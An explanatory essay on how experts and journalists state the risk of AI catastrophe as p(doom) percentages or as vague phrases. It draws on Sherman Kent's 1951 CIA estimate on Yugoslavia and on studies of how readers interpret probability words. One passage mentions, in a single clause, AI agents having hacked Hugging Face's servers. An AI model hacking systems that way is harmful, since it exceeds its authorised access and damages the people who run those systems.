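# Words or numbers for the risk of AI catastrophe

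## How people state the risk of AI catastrophe today

An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a comparable and lasting loss, caused by AI. Researchers who worry about one usually think people could use very capable AI systems as weapons or lose control of them. Neither has happened on that scale, so nobody can calculate a rate from past cases. Anyone who publicly states the risk has to report a personal judgement. Some people give a percentage, and others use words such as "not zero", "very low" or "a serious possibility".

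In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, put the risk of catastrophic harm from AI at 10 to 20%, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. He said this was more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate. He was answering Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had put the chance that AI destroys the world by 2030 at 0%. Axios' explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, at 10 to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, and the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. In October 2026 Alex Turner, formerly a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the risk of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*.

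Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, described the risk in words rather than numbers. She said in August that it is "not zero" and that anything beyond that "is just me guessing" (Royle 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, said in July 2025 that he has no number because one "would imply a level of precision that is not there" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). He called the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible". According to Axios, Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs and a long-standing sceptic, said that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

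Whether people use percentages or words doesn't reliably show how worried they are. Huang used a number to dismiss the risk. Ibrahim signed a 2023 statement that called for treating extinction from AI as seriously as nuclear war, and Hassabis declined to give a figure but said in the same answer that research on the risks probably needs ten times more effort. People also switch between numbers and words. When a CBS interviewer asked Hinton for a number in March 2023, he laughed and said it was somewhere between nought and 100 percent. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* records that he would go no further than "not inconceivable".

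### Subjective probability, p(doom) and probability phrases

Hinton's 10 to 20% is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person believes that something will happen, given what that person knows. For example, someone who sees dark clouds might put the chance of rain this afternoon at 70%. A neighbour who has just checked the radar may say 30%, and neither has miscalculated, because they have different information. A car insurer's estimate of the chance that a driver will crash next year is better supported, since the insurer has records of many thousands of similar drivers.

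P(doom) is the informal name for the probability a person gives to AI causing a catastrophe, as in "my p(doom) is 10%". The notation comes from probability theory, where p(x) is the probability of x. L'Express's *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, relying on a 2023 New York Times article, traces the first use to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with making it popular. People often give their p(doom) without defining the event or the period it covers. According to Axios, some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

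A probability phrase is a word or phrase that conveys likelihood without a number, such as "unlikely" in "Rain is unlikely this afternoon" or Coxon's "could", quoted below. Bloomberg, in a September 2026 article that Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* relayed in Greek, used two to answer whether AI will kill everyone: probably not, but the odds remain worryingly high. "Probably not" puts the chance below a half, but readers can't tell how far below, because "worryingly high" could mean 30% to one person and 1% to another.

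### How p(doom) reached the general press

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hours later Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (roughly, getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly agreed and gave a figure. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes him on the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". The BBC counted more than 10 million views of the post, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*.

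The BBC's Newsnight then put the figure to Hinton. As NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) recounts the exchange of 9 September, he said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, and then that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, checked that she had heard him correctly. He said yes, and she said "Wow… oh my God." Hinton also told her that it would be very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%, a remark that appears in NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*

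Explainers and further warnings followed within days. On 14 September a former Google DeepMind employee told the public that AI could "kill all humans" (CNA, *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'*, 2026). By 23 September the Financial Times columnist Harford was calling the term p(doom) "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). He was not sure why Hubinger's post had struck a nerve when AI insiders had said such things for years. He thought it might be the timing, soon after AI agents had hacked the servers of the company Hugging Face, or the post's cheerful exclamation mark. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that nobody has a validated method for producing p(doom) figures, reposted a 2024 essay of theirs as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* because,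 they said, p(doom) talk now drove public debate and policy attention "to an unprecedented degree".

Journalists did not always repeat Hubinger's figure accurately. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the correct period, "within the next decade", in its body, but the summary at the top has "this decade". The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) moves the deadline to 2030 and attributes the forecast to a "whistleblower", which fits Coxon better than Hubinger. L’Express named Coxon and dropped the "more than". Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, so a chance above 10% by 2030 is a much stronger claim. Writers most likely merged his post with Coxon's "end of the decade". Nearly all of them kept the 10%, but some changed the deadline or the forecaster, which shows that numerical forecasts can be misreported too.

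### Event, period and likelihood

A complete statement of risk includes an event, a period and a likelihood. A speaker can be exact about one and vague about the others, and most of the statements above omit at least one or leave it vague.

| Speaker | Likelihood | Event | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade | CBS News |
| Hinton | 10 to 20% | catastrophic harm | none given | NDTV Profit |
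| Amodei | 25% | the future goes "really, really badly" | none given | Royle |
| Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "doom" | none given | Axios |
| Huang | 0% | AI destroys the world | by 2030 | NDTV Profit |
| Coxon | "could" | AI kills everyone | by the end of the decade | L.A. Times |
| Ibrahim | "not zero" | human extinction | none given | Royle |
| Hassabis | "definitely non-zero" | civilisation destroys itself | none given | Lex Fridman Podcast |
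| LeCun | "a lot less likely" than nuclear holocaust | "doom" | none given | Axios |

The meaning of a risk estimate depends on the event it refers to. Reporters have attached Hinton's figure of 10 to 20% to different outcomes. Fortune gives it as the chance that AI systems take control away from people, Royle as the chance of human extinction within three decades, and NDTV Profit as the chance of catastrophic harm. If AI ruled and people lived on, that would count as a takeover but not as extinction. A reader of all three articles cannot tell whether Hinton changed his mind, whether he thinks takeover would mean extinction, or whether reporters paraphrased him loosely. Hassabis's interviewer asked for the probability that human civilisation destroys itself, and the question did not mention AI.

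The choice of which event to ask about can change an estimate of AI risk more than fivefold. The Irish Times reports a study that asked 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts about AI. The estimate was 2.1% for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the population and 0.38% for extinction by the end of the century.

The meaning of an estimate also depends on the period it covers. Harford describes a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems act as the forecasters. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. If someone quoted either figure without its date, the audience couldn't tell a near danger from one spread over a generation. Hubinger gave a number for the risk over the decade but used a word for the risk today. In a follow-up post, reported in Hindustan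 Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, he called the risk from present models "low", a word that Anthropic also uses in its risk assessments, and said that his worry was superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

That leaves the likelihood, where words and numbers differ less than they seem to. "More than 10%" is a lower bound, so strictly it fits both a speaker who believes 11% and one who believes 90%. "Not zero" is a much lower bound and fits anything from one in a trillion to near certainty. Nobody expects a person who believes 90% to say "not zero", and listeners use expectations like this to narrow the range, each in their own way. LeCun's comparison sets an upper limit, but a listener can turn it into a number only by knowing LeCun's estimate of the odds of nuclear war.

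A speaker may also leave a condition unstated. Turner said the outcome "depends on what we do next" and urged companies to slow their largest training runs. It is unclear whether his estimate of one in three assumes that they will.

Precise figures at least let a reader see how far apart the speakers are. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania cites a December 2024 survey of researchers on the risk of extinction or extreme disempowerment. A quarter of them gave 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter gave 25% or more, including some who said 100%. Hanania concluded that the field cannot agree on anything. Almost all of these researchers could have described the risk as "not zero", which would have hidden their disagreement.

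### Three ways of not giving a number

People who decline to give a figure may be doing quite different things.

Hassabis says he has no number, because it is too uncertain how fast the technology will develop and how controllable it will be for a figure to mean anything. He had said much the same in an earlier interview. *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis* summarises him as saying that nobody knows, since Hinton and LeCun disagree, and that it is "nonsense to put a probability on it". Ibrahim's position is less clear, since "Just me guessing" could mean that she has no figure in mind or that she has a hunch she does not think she should publish.

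Other people may have a number but keep it private. Coxon alleges something close to this. According to International Business Times, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. This is one former employee's account, and he describes fear without naming anyone or reporting numerical estimates. An outsider who hears someone say "not zero" can't tell whether that person has no number or a private estimate of 30%, because the speaker could truthfully say it in either case.

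Some ranges are too wide to be useful, depending on what someone wants to do with them. In the interview where Hinton gave 10 to 20% for a takeover, Fortune also quotes him as saying that the probability is "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%", and that pretty much all the experts can agree on that. Most no doubt can, because the range excludes so little. Yampolskiy's 99.99% and Huang's 0% would both fall outside it, if they were about the same event. A government that would act on any risk above 1% could use Hinton's range to decide, but one that would act only above 20% would learn almost nothing from it.

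Each of these statements can be judged by whether readers learn what the speaker believes and whether anyone can hold the speaker to it later. Ibrahim's readers learn that she does not dismiss extinction, but not whether she puts the chance at one in a million or one in three, and only a proof that extinction is impossible could show her wrong. Hubinger's readers learn much more, but if humanity is alive and well in September 2036, he can fairly reply that his figure allowed an almost 90% chance of that, and if everyone has died, nobody will be left to ask him. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague experts was to define the forecast, set a deadline and wait, but Harford points out that when the forecast is the death of all humans, waiting is "not wholly satisfactory". It is easier to test whether readers learn what a speaker believes, and Sherman Kent, an intelligence analyst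 at the CIA, had reason to do so in 1951 over the words "serious possibility".

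## Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility" estimate of 1951

Sherman Kent worked at the CIA from 1950 until he retired in 1967. A CIA essay on his career credits him, more than anyone else, with founding intelligence analysis as a profession. He sat on the Board of National Estimates, a small panel that oversaw the drafting of National Intelligence Estimates. Each estimate gave the American intelligence agencies' agreed judgement on one question, and its readers included the president's office and the State Department.

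In early 1951, US intelligence agencies were assessing whether the Soviet Union or its allies would invade Yugoslavia, whose communist leader, Tito, had broken with Moscow. They issued their estimate, NIE-29, on 20 March. The CIA's *Yugoslavia*, a briefing paper from later that spring, reproduces the main conclusion. The drafters said they could not tell whether the Kremlin had decided to attack, and described three ways it might be weighing the danger of a wider war. They concluded that, given the military and propaganda preparations in the neighbouring Soviet satellites, "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility".

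The estimate went through other wordings first. The 13 February version of the CIA's *NIE-29* (1951) called an attack a possibility that "cannot be overlooked" and said recent signs neither proved nor disproved an intention to launch one. The board's revised *NIE-29*, a week later, called it "a serious possibility". Someone proposed "a real possibility" in a revision of 2 March, but "serious" was back by 20 March. None of these versions gives odds.

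*Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent's article for the CIA's internal journal, recounts that a few days after the estimate came out, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the board had meant. Kent said his own estimate was around 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, or 65%. The chairman was jolted, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant when they agreed to the wording. Each gave a different figure, and the answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

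The disagreement within the board troubled Kent and his colleague Max Foster more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. Some members had thought an attack improbable and others very probable, yet they had all approved the same sentence without noticing that they disagreed. NIE-29 was the twenty-ninth estimate in five months, and Kent wondered whether the board had been "seeming to agree" all that time without really agreeing.

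The agencies used the phrase again after Kent's discovery. On 4 May 1951, they wrote in the CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* that new military preparations gave "added emphasis" to the "serious possibility" of an attack, though not enough to conclude that one would take place. A reader who had put the odds at 20% and one who had put them at 65% would both have raised their estimates, but nobody had specified by how much. The Soviet bloc never invaded Yugoslavia, but this doesn't show whether the board was wrong, because a member who believed the odds were 20% and one who believed they were 80% could both have accepted its sentence.

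### Five grades instead of eleven

Kent concluded that the board had been trying to quote odds, as the chairman assumed, and had done it badly. He and Foster set out to assign odds to the words, beginning with 11 words or phrases that seemed to convey 11 different degrees of likelihood. Kent soon saw that intelligence data were too inexact to justify such sharp distinctions, and that even if an analyst could arrive at exact odds, a reader would not recover them from the word.

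So they started again from the numbers and kept only five grades. The table gives Kent's figures, with the range that each margin implies.

| Kent's phrase | Probability | Margin | Implied range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points | 20–40% |
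| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points | 2–12% |

Kent did not intend the scale to be exact. The ranges leave a gap between 12 and 20%. He also explains "unlikely", a synonym for "probably not", elsewhere as odds of three to one against, which is 25% rather than the scale's 30%.

Kent's lower grades cause the most trouble when applied to the risk of AI catastrophe. If Hubinger's "more than 10%" means 11%, then on Kent's chart AI will "almost certainly not" kill all humans in the next decade. Hinton's 10 to 20% runs from the same grade, through a range the chart doesn't name, to the bottom of "probably not". Few people who heard "almost certainly not" or "probably not" would guess that the speaker was alarmed.

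Kent saw that words for probability could mislead readers. He told them that if an estimate called it "almost certain" that Castro would not shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, there was still an appreciable chance, perhaps 5%, that he would try. In a note, he considered an important event with a 30% chance. His chart's word for it was "improbable", but he thought this would probably convey "a much more negative attitude than you intend". His only advice was to use more words. He did not suggest printing the 30%, which would have solved the problem.

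### Poets and mathematicians

Some colleagues liked the chart. A few pinned copies to their office walls, and some wanted to print it inside the back cover of every estimate. Others laughed at it or took no interest. Its most determined opponents were the people Kent called "poets", in contrast to "mathematicians" like himself. He admitted that he meant the name as mild disapproval.

The poets held that a writer on speculative human affairs can get across only a general idea. One of them told Kent that he was no mathematician and resembled a sociologist who uses artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision". They found loose expressions such as "may well" and "just possible" useful and wanted to keep them. Kent gave the example of a sentence in which the Soviet leader Khrushchev "may well" have had something in the back of his mind. The "well" suggests higher odds than "may"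 alone. The poets would answer that the analyst has no evidence for "probably", so a suggestion is the most he can honestly offer. Kent called this "fudging" because the writer conveys odds he would not be willing to state.

Kent granted that the poets had one strong point. There are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and such readers will miss the meaning of a carefully chosen word. A writer who aims at a general impression may therefore succeed where a precise writer fails. Kent wrote that he saw the truth in this and deplored it. It is a serious objection to his chart, since defined words work only on people who know the definitions. It has less force against a plain percentage, which needs no definition, although readers can still differ over whether 10% is a lot or a little.

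The mathematicians couldn't agree among themselves either. Officers who graded incoming reports used "possibly true" for the middle of their scale. Specialists who interpreted aerial photographs used "possible" for an identification that was more likely than any other, which Kent would have called "probable". People kept introducing synonyms, and no drafter could tell the director of the CIA that the words he had just written were against the rules. After Foster left, Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and nagged his colleagues instead.

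In a note to a later reprint, the CIA's editors wrote that Kent's efforts "did not prevail". Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, studied 50 words for probability in the key judgements of estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s. The most common by far was "will", which expresses no doubt and occurred over 700 times. American agencies did adopt official scales, but decades after Kent's chart.

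### The bare word "possible"

Before Kent and Foster drew their chart, they settled Kent's first rule, which covered cases where an analyst should give no odds. Accounts of the Yugoslav estimate often describe the chart but leave out this rule.

Kent used the example of a briefing about a foreign airfield. An officer can state the length of the runway as a fact because a reconnaissance camera has recorded it. He can say the field is "almost certainly" military because the only aircraft on it are military, and Kent put such a case at about 90%. Whether the foreign government will lengthen the runway is harder to judge, because the government may not have decided. The officer may still write "probably" if the logic of the situation supports it, or he may write "possible", which commits him only to the view that the extension is neither certain nor impossible.

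Kent wanted analysts to reserve "possible" for important matters whose likelihood they could not estimate more closely. At a racecourse, he wrote, it is possible that any of ten horses will win, even the one with three legs, but the evidence also justifies quoting overwhelming odds against that horse. Intelligence analysts often have no such evidence about matters they must report. Kent's "short and proper way out" in those cases was to call the event possible and add no odds. He hoped that restricting the word in this way would alert readers to the need for contingency planning, meaning preparation for an event whether or not anyone expects it. He added that this might fail if analysts had already dulled readers with "possibles" of little consequence.

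The signal worked only if "possible" stood alone, so Kent ruled that "the word 'possible' (and its cognates) must not be modified." This excluded "barely possible", "a distinct possibility" and "a serious possibility". He accepted "conceivable", "could", "may", "might" and "perhaps" as substitutes but banned modifying them too, which excluded "might well".

Both sides of the argument over p(doom) can therefore cite Kent. Those who want a figure can point to his demand that an analyst who can judge the odds commit to one of the five grades. Those who decline to give one can use his last paragraph, where he advises calling an important matter "possible", with no modifier, if it "cannot be assigned an order of likelihood". He had no patience with writers who suggest odds in a way that lets them later deny having given any.

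Kent's permission to refuse covers few cases, because he thought estimates were rarely impossible to make. He thought the everyday problem was the estimate that is "difficult but not impossible". He gives no test for telling the two apart, and the Yugoslav case shows how hard that can be. The Soviets may not have reached a decision, and the drafters wrote that it was "impossible to determine" which course the Kremlin would adopt. Kent still believed that the evidence justified quoting odds, and he had 65% in mind. By his example, experts should estimate an outcome even if it depends on choices nobody has made yet. The same would apply to AI catastrophe, which depends on what companies and governments decide over the coming years.

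Kent also knew that officials sometimes press analysts for numbers they cannot support. If an analyst replied that something was impossible to estimate, his superiors might ask what he was paid for. Or they might flatter him, saying that they needed figures on Chinese long-range missiles six years ahead, that nobody expected him to be very accurate, and that if he refused they would have to ask people who knew far less. Analysts usually gave in, but they protected themselves by giving ranges and calling the result "assumptions for planning" rather than an "estimate". Once they overprinted the tables in red with a ban on using them without the accompanying cautions. Hubinger had no such protection for a figure he posted on X, and within days some newspapers had given it the wrong deadline.

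### "Not zero" and "a serious possibility" of AI catastrophe

"Not zero" is very close to wording that Kent approved. He noted that statisticians and scientists sometimes define "possible" as "non-zero probability", and called this "much to my taste". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has also spoken of a "non-zero chance" that AI could kill everyone. Ibrahim's "not zero" fits the rule especially well because she added that anything beyond it would be guessing, so the listener knows she is offering no odds. Extinction is also important enough to qualify.

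It is less clear that Ibrahim meets Kent's other condition, that the odds are beyond estimating. Axios observes that there is no scientific way to determine them, but there was none for an invasion of Yugoslavia either, and Kent's 65% was his own judgement. Kent's rule requires Ibrahim to choose a grade if she has a rough figure that she would act on; otherwise, she is right to say "not zero".

Hassabis's "definitely non-zero" also passes, but his "probably non-negligible" does not. "Non-negligible" suggests the chance is big enough to matter without indicating how big, which is the practice Kent wanted to stop.

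Kent was writing for a small circle of officials who could have learned his convention. He acknowledged that in ordinary speech "possible" often means a low chance, below 40, 30 or 20%. A member of the public who hears that the risk is "not zero" may well think the speaker means "barely above zero". A speaker who uses the phrase to decline to give odds can be honest by Kent's standard and still reassure people unintentionally.

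"A serious possibility" of AI catastrophe breaks the rule, as the phrase did in 1951, by attaching an adjective to "possibility". Kent complained that such adjectives take a word from "the cellar of odds" and make it "do duty upstairs", and nobody can tell how high a probability is meant. For an event this bad, "serious" is also ambiguous because it could describe either the likelihood or the harm.

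Paul Christiano, a long-standing AI safety researcher, used wording close to "serious possibility" in September 2026. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". One reader could take "meaningful" as 2% and another as 40%. The context is informative too. Christiano had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people could make it safe, and he gave the warning as he announced that he was joining the safety team at OpenAI's nonprofit, so the risk he sees is large enough to affect where he works. He could have explained this and also given a rough grade.

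Coxon's statement that AI "could kill us all" follows Kent's rule, since "could" is on Kent's list and Coxon left it unmodified. But Kent pointed out that the word is also ambiguous. When an analyst wrote that the Soviets "could" develop a certain radar, he might mean only that they were able to, with no evidence that they were trying. Similarly, "AI could kill us all" might mean that AI will have the power to do so, or that it may actually happen. A person can believe the first and give the second a very low probability.

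### Phrases that protect the writer

Kent suspected that people choose vague phrases partly to protect themselves. In a passage headed "The Lurking Weasel", he wrote that analysts, consciously or not, look for an expression that seems to have a definite meaning but "absolves us completely of the responsibility", or at least puts some distance between them and the judgement. His first example was "serious possibility", which lets an analyst point to the word "serious" if the attack comes and to "possibility" if it doesn't.

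Other words obscure who is making the judgement. An analyst who writes that something "appears" or "seems" to be so does not say to whom, and in Kent's view becomes "everybody or nobody at all". Kent thought "reportedly" was worse, since reports range from almost certain truth to almost certain nonsense. He also objected to the verb "to risk". Saying that a country is willing to risk war combines two judgements, how likely the country thinks war is and how bad it thinks war would be. The noun has the same problem in "meaningful risk", which could mean a small chance of an enormous loss or a large chance of a lesser one.

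Kent's evidence that analysts used vague phrases to dodge responsibility is his own experience. He included himself in the accusation, which makes it more believable, but he did not measure how often this happened and how often analysts failed to notice that a phrase was vague. The 1951 episode suggests that they failed to notice. Kent and Foster were badly shaken to learn that the board members disagreed, but members who had picked "serious possibility" to hide their views from each other would have expected disagreement. Coxon's allegation that AI executives "couch their phrasing" to sound sensible is a stronger charge, because it requires them to know what they are leaving out.

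Kent's remedy was to make the judgement "unmistakable" and "unmistakably ours". An expert who openly refuses to estimate can meet that standard, because the refusal is clearly his and anyone may ask him to justify it. "A serious possibility" is harder to criticise, because a critic must first establish what it meant.

### The CIA's survey of analysts and policy officers

Kent's evidence came only from his conversations. In the same issue of the journal, in autumn 1964, his colleague David Wark published a survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, with answers from 240 intelligence analysts at the CIA, the State Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and from 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. He gave the analysts 41 expressions and asked them to mark the chances out of 100 that each conveyed, in steps of ten, or to mark "Not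 Applicable" if no number fit. The policy officers answered a shorter version. Wark counted a consensus on an expression when at least 70% of respondents answered within 10 points of the most frequent answer.

| Phrase | Most frequent answer, analysts | Most frequent answer, policy officers | Analysts within 10 points | Policy officers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90 | 90 | 99% | 94% |
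| Probably | 75 | 70 | 90% | 86% |
| Serious possibility | 60 | 70 | 49% | 55% |
| Possibly | 50 | 50 | 53% | 51% |
| Could | 50 | 50 | 60% | 56% |
| Probably not | 20 | 20 | 85% | 76% |
| Some slight chance | 10 | 10 | 77% | 79% |

Readers disagreed widely about "serious possibility." Only about half of each group came within 10 points of the most frequent answer, the analysts' answers had two peaks, and the significant range ran from 25 to 95. Thirteen years after the Yugoslav estimate, professionals still read the phrase about as differently as the board had. The policy officers most often read it as 70, higher than the analysts' 60 and Kent's 65, whereas the State Department readers of 1951 had read it as far lower. This was an exception, since the two groups' most frequent answers were the same for most phrases, and where they differed the policy officers usually gave the lower figure.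 Even a writer who knew that people misread "serious possibility" could not have corrected for it, because he would not have known whether they would read it as too high or too low.

The survey gives Kent's chart more support. Readers largely agreed on what "almost certainly" and "probably" meant, at levels close to his, without having to learn any definitions. They also agreed on "probably not", but put it at 20%, while Kent had put it at 30%. An analyst who followed the chart and wrote "probably not" for a 30% danger would have left most readers thinking the danger was smaller, much as Kent had feared.

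Wark's figure for "possibly" is easy to misread because he recorded only the midpoint when someone marked a range. He notes that Kent's reading of "possible", anything from 10 to 90, would have become 50. The answers recorded as 50 therefore come both from people who thought "possibly" meant even odds and from people who thought it gave no odds.

Only one of the 303 respondents rejected numbers for every expression, which Wark took as a sign that the great majority accepted putting numbers on such words. He conceded that people who disapproved had probably not replied. He also ran the survey informally and could not rule out collusion within offices. As a partial check, he repeated some of the expressions in sentences from real intelligence documents, with the names of people and countries changed, and the most frequent answers stayed within 10 points. He did not vary how bad the event was,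 so we can't tell from his figures whether readers would take "a serious possibility" of human extinction to mean the same odds as "a serious possibility" of a border war.

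## How readers turn risk words into probabilities

Psychologists have repeated Wark's exercise many times since 1964, usually by asking people what percentage a word conveys. Some also varied the event the word described, which Wark had not done, and found that people gave the same word different probabilities for different events. So when readers see the risk of AI catastrophe described as "very low", they infer a probability partly from the phrase and partly from what they already believe about the event and the speaker.

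### How widely readings vary

*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 in which people translated words into percentages. It averaged the answers for each of the 35 phrases that at least four studies had covered. The averages climb fairly evenly from about 7% for "impossible" to about 95% for "definite", with "perhaps" at 50% and "reasonably possible" at 62%. Vogel and colleagues concluded that there is a common vocabulary for degrees of probability.

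An average can hide disagreement, so that conclusion is too generous. If half of a group reads "likely" as 60% and the other half as 90%, the average is 75%, a number nobody chose. In one of the pooled studies, from 1989, individual answers for "likely" ranged from 50 to 95%. Results also differed between studies, and for 29 of the 35 phrases the differences were too large to attribute to chance. Most samples were small, with a median of 70 people, and about half consisted of students.

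People agree more on the order of risk phrases than on the probabilities they express. Vogel and colleagues cite a comparison in which British, Greek and Malaysian samples ranked 23 phrases in much the same order but gave them considerably different numbers. Readers usually know that "probable" means more likely than "possible", but not how much more likely.

Kucharski, in *CAPphrase* (2026), collected far more answers through an online quiz. More than 5,000 people gave a percentage from 0 to 100 for each of 19 phrases, shown in random order. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated medians and ranges from all 5,174 sets of answers. The last column leaves out the lowest and highest tenths of answers.

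| Phrase | Median answer | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| Could happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |
| Improbable | 10% | 1–30% |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 1–20% |
| Remote chance | 5% | 1–20% |
| Almost no chance | 2% | 1–10% |

Readers' interpretations varied most for "realistic possibility", which is similar to the phrase that troubled Kent. British officials define it as a 40 to 50% chance, as Kucharski notes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, his article on the results. The median reader's estimate was above that range.

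That ranking is based on differences in percentage points. For a catastrophe, the ratio between two readings matters more, since a 20% danger is twenty times as bad as the same danger at 1%. Phrases for low probabilities are the vaguest by ratio. The top of the range for "highly unlikely" is twenty times the bottom, compared with about three times for "realistic possibility". People who call the risk of AI catastrophe low are therefore using the phrases on which readers differ most by ratio.

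A speaker can't do much to prevent this disagreement by studying the audience. Kucharski found that Americans gave estimates only about 1.03 times as high as Britons did for the same phrase, and that people aged 55 to 64 gave estimates 0.97 times as high as those aged 35 to 44. Most of the disagreement was between individuals within these groups. According to research that Vogel and colleagues cite, individuals tend to use such words consistently, but most don't realise that other people use them differently. Kucharski's respondents were volunteers, mainly from Britain and the United States, and Thimons notes that they were highly educated, so the general public might well vary more.

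The quiz also gave people phrases without an event, and the median answer for "could happen" was 40%, roughly four times the threshold in Hubinger's "more than 10%". Probably few readers thought Coxon meant about 40% when he warned that AI "could kill us all", because they knew what event he was describing, and that changes how people read "could".

### What readers already believe about the event

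The base rate of an event is how often events of that kind happen. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) gives the example of a "slight chance" of rain, which people take to mean a higher probability in London than in Madrid.

*Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* reports two experiments on this. In the first, professional weather forecasters interpreted statements about medical situations. In the second, students read pairs of similar forecasts in which one event was more likely than the other to begin with. A separate group had rated how likely each event was. The more likely an event seemed beforehand, the higher the probability people gave to neutral words such as "possible" and to stronger ones such as "usually", and the effect was large.

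Readers who use base rates to interpret risk words aren't necessarily making a mistake. If a doctor tells a patient with a cough that he "possibly" has a cold, and then that he "possibly" has a rare tropical disease, the doctor presumably knows that colds are more common and expects the patient to know it too. This works because both of them have roughly the same base rates in mind.

Speakers and readers have no such common starting point for AI catastrophe. One reader may think of all the technologies that people once feared, none of which wiped out humanity, and start from a probability near zero. Another may think of the many species that humans, a more intelligent species, have driven to extinction. If both hear that an AI catastrophe is "possible", the first may take that to mean a fraction of a percent and the second 30%. Each would then think that the speaker roughly agrees with them.

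A percentage limits this but doesn't completely prevent it. Patt and Schrag describe a 1999 experiment by Windschitl and Weber, who told people that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria. Some thought the traveller was going to Calcutta, and others thought Honolulu. When asked to put the 30% into words, the Calcutta group chose phrases that implied a higher chance, such as "somewhat unlikely" where the Honolulu group chose "quite unlikely". The Calcutta group also remembered a higher percentage when asked to recall it later.

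### The severity effect

People also read the same phrase differently depending on how bad the event would be. The best-known early evidence is in Weber and Hilton's *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990). Patt and Schrag describe one of its experiments, in which people imagined a doctor telling them they had, for example, a "slight chance" of a medical condition. The conditions ranged from warts to stomach ulcers to skin cancer. People then estimated the percentage the doctor had in mind.

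People at first gave risk words lower percentages when the words described more serious medical conditions. Weber and Hilton attributed this to base rates, because people generally assume that serious illnesses are rarer. When they told people that the conditions were all equally common, the percentages rose with severity, which is the severity effect, but fell again for life-threatening conditions. People read "slight chance" as a lower probability for cancer than for moderately severe conditions.

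Weber and Hilton suggested that people gave higher percentages because a severe event draws attention to higher probabilities, which they called a "worry effect". They also found strong effects of context that neither severity nor base rates could explain. Other researchers have since confirmed that severity matters, including Harris and Corner (2011), who ran experiments on environmental risks. Later papers often cite the 1990 study simply as evidence that people read a phrase as more probable when the event is worse, although the percentages in that study fell for life-threatening conditions.

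Severity also affects how people react to numbers. In *The Effect of Catastrophe Potential on the Interpretation of Numerical Probabilities* (1997), participants judged how large a probability of 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 was for each of 30 hazards, 15 of which could cause a catastrophe. They rated the same number as larger when the hazard could cause a catastrophe, and a second study that allowed for base rates had similar results. Still, someone who feels that 1 in 1,000 is a large chance of disaster knows the figure and can repeat it or compare it with another estimate, whereas someone told only that disaster is "unlikely" can't recover the number the speaker had in mind.

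### Tact and exaggeration

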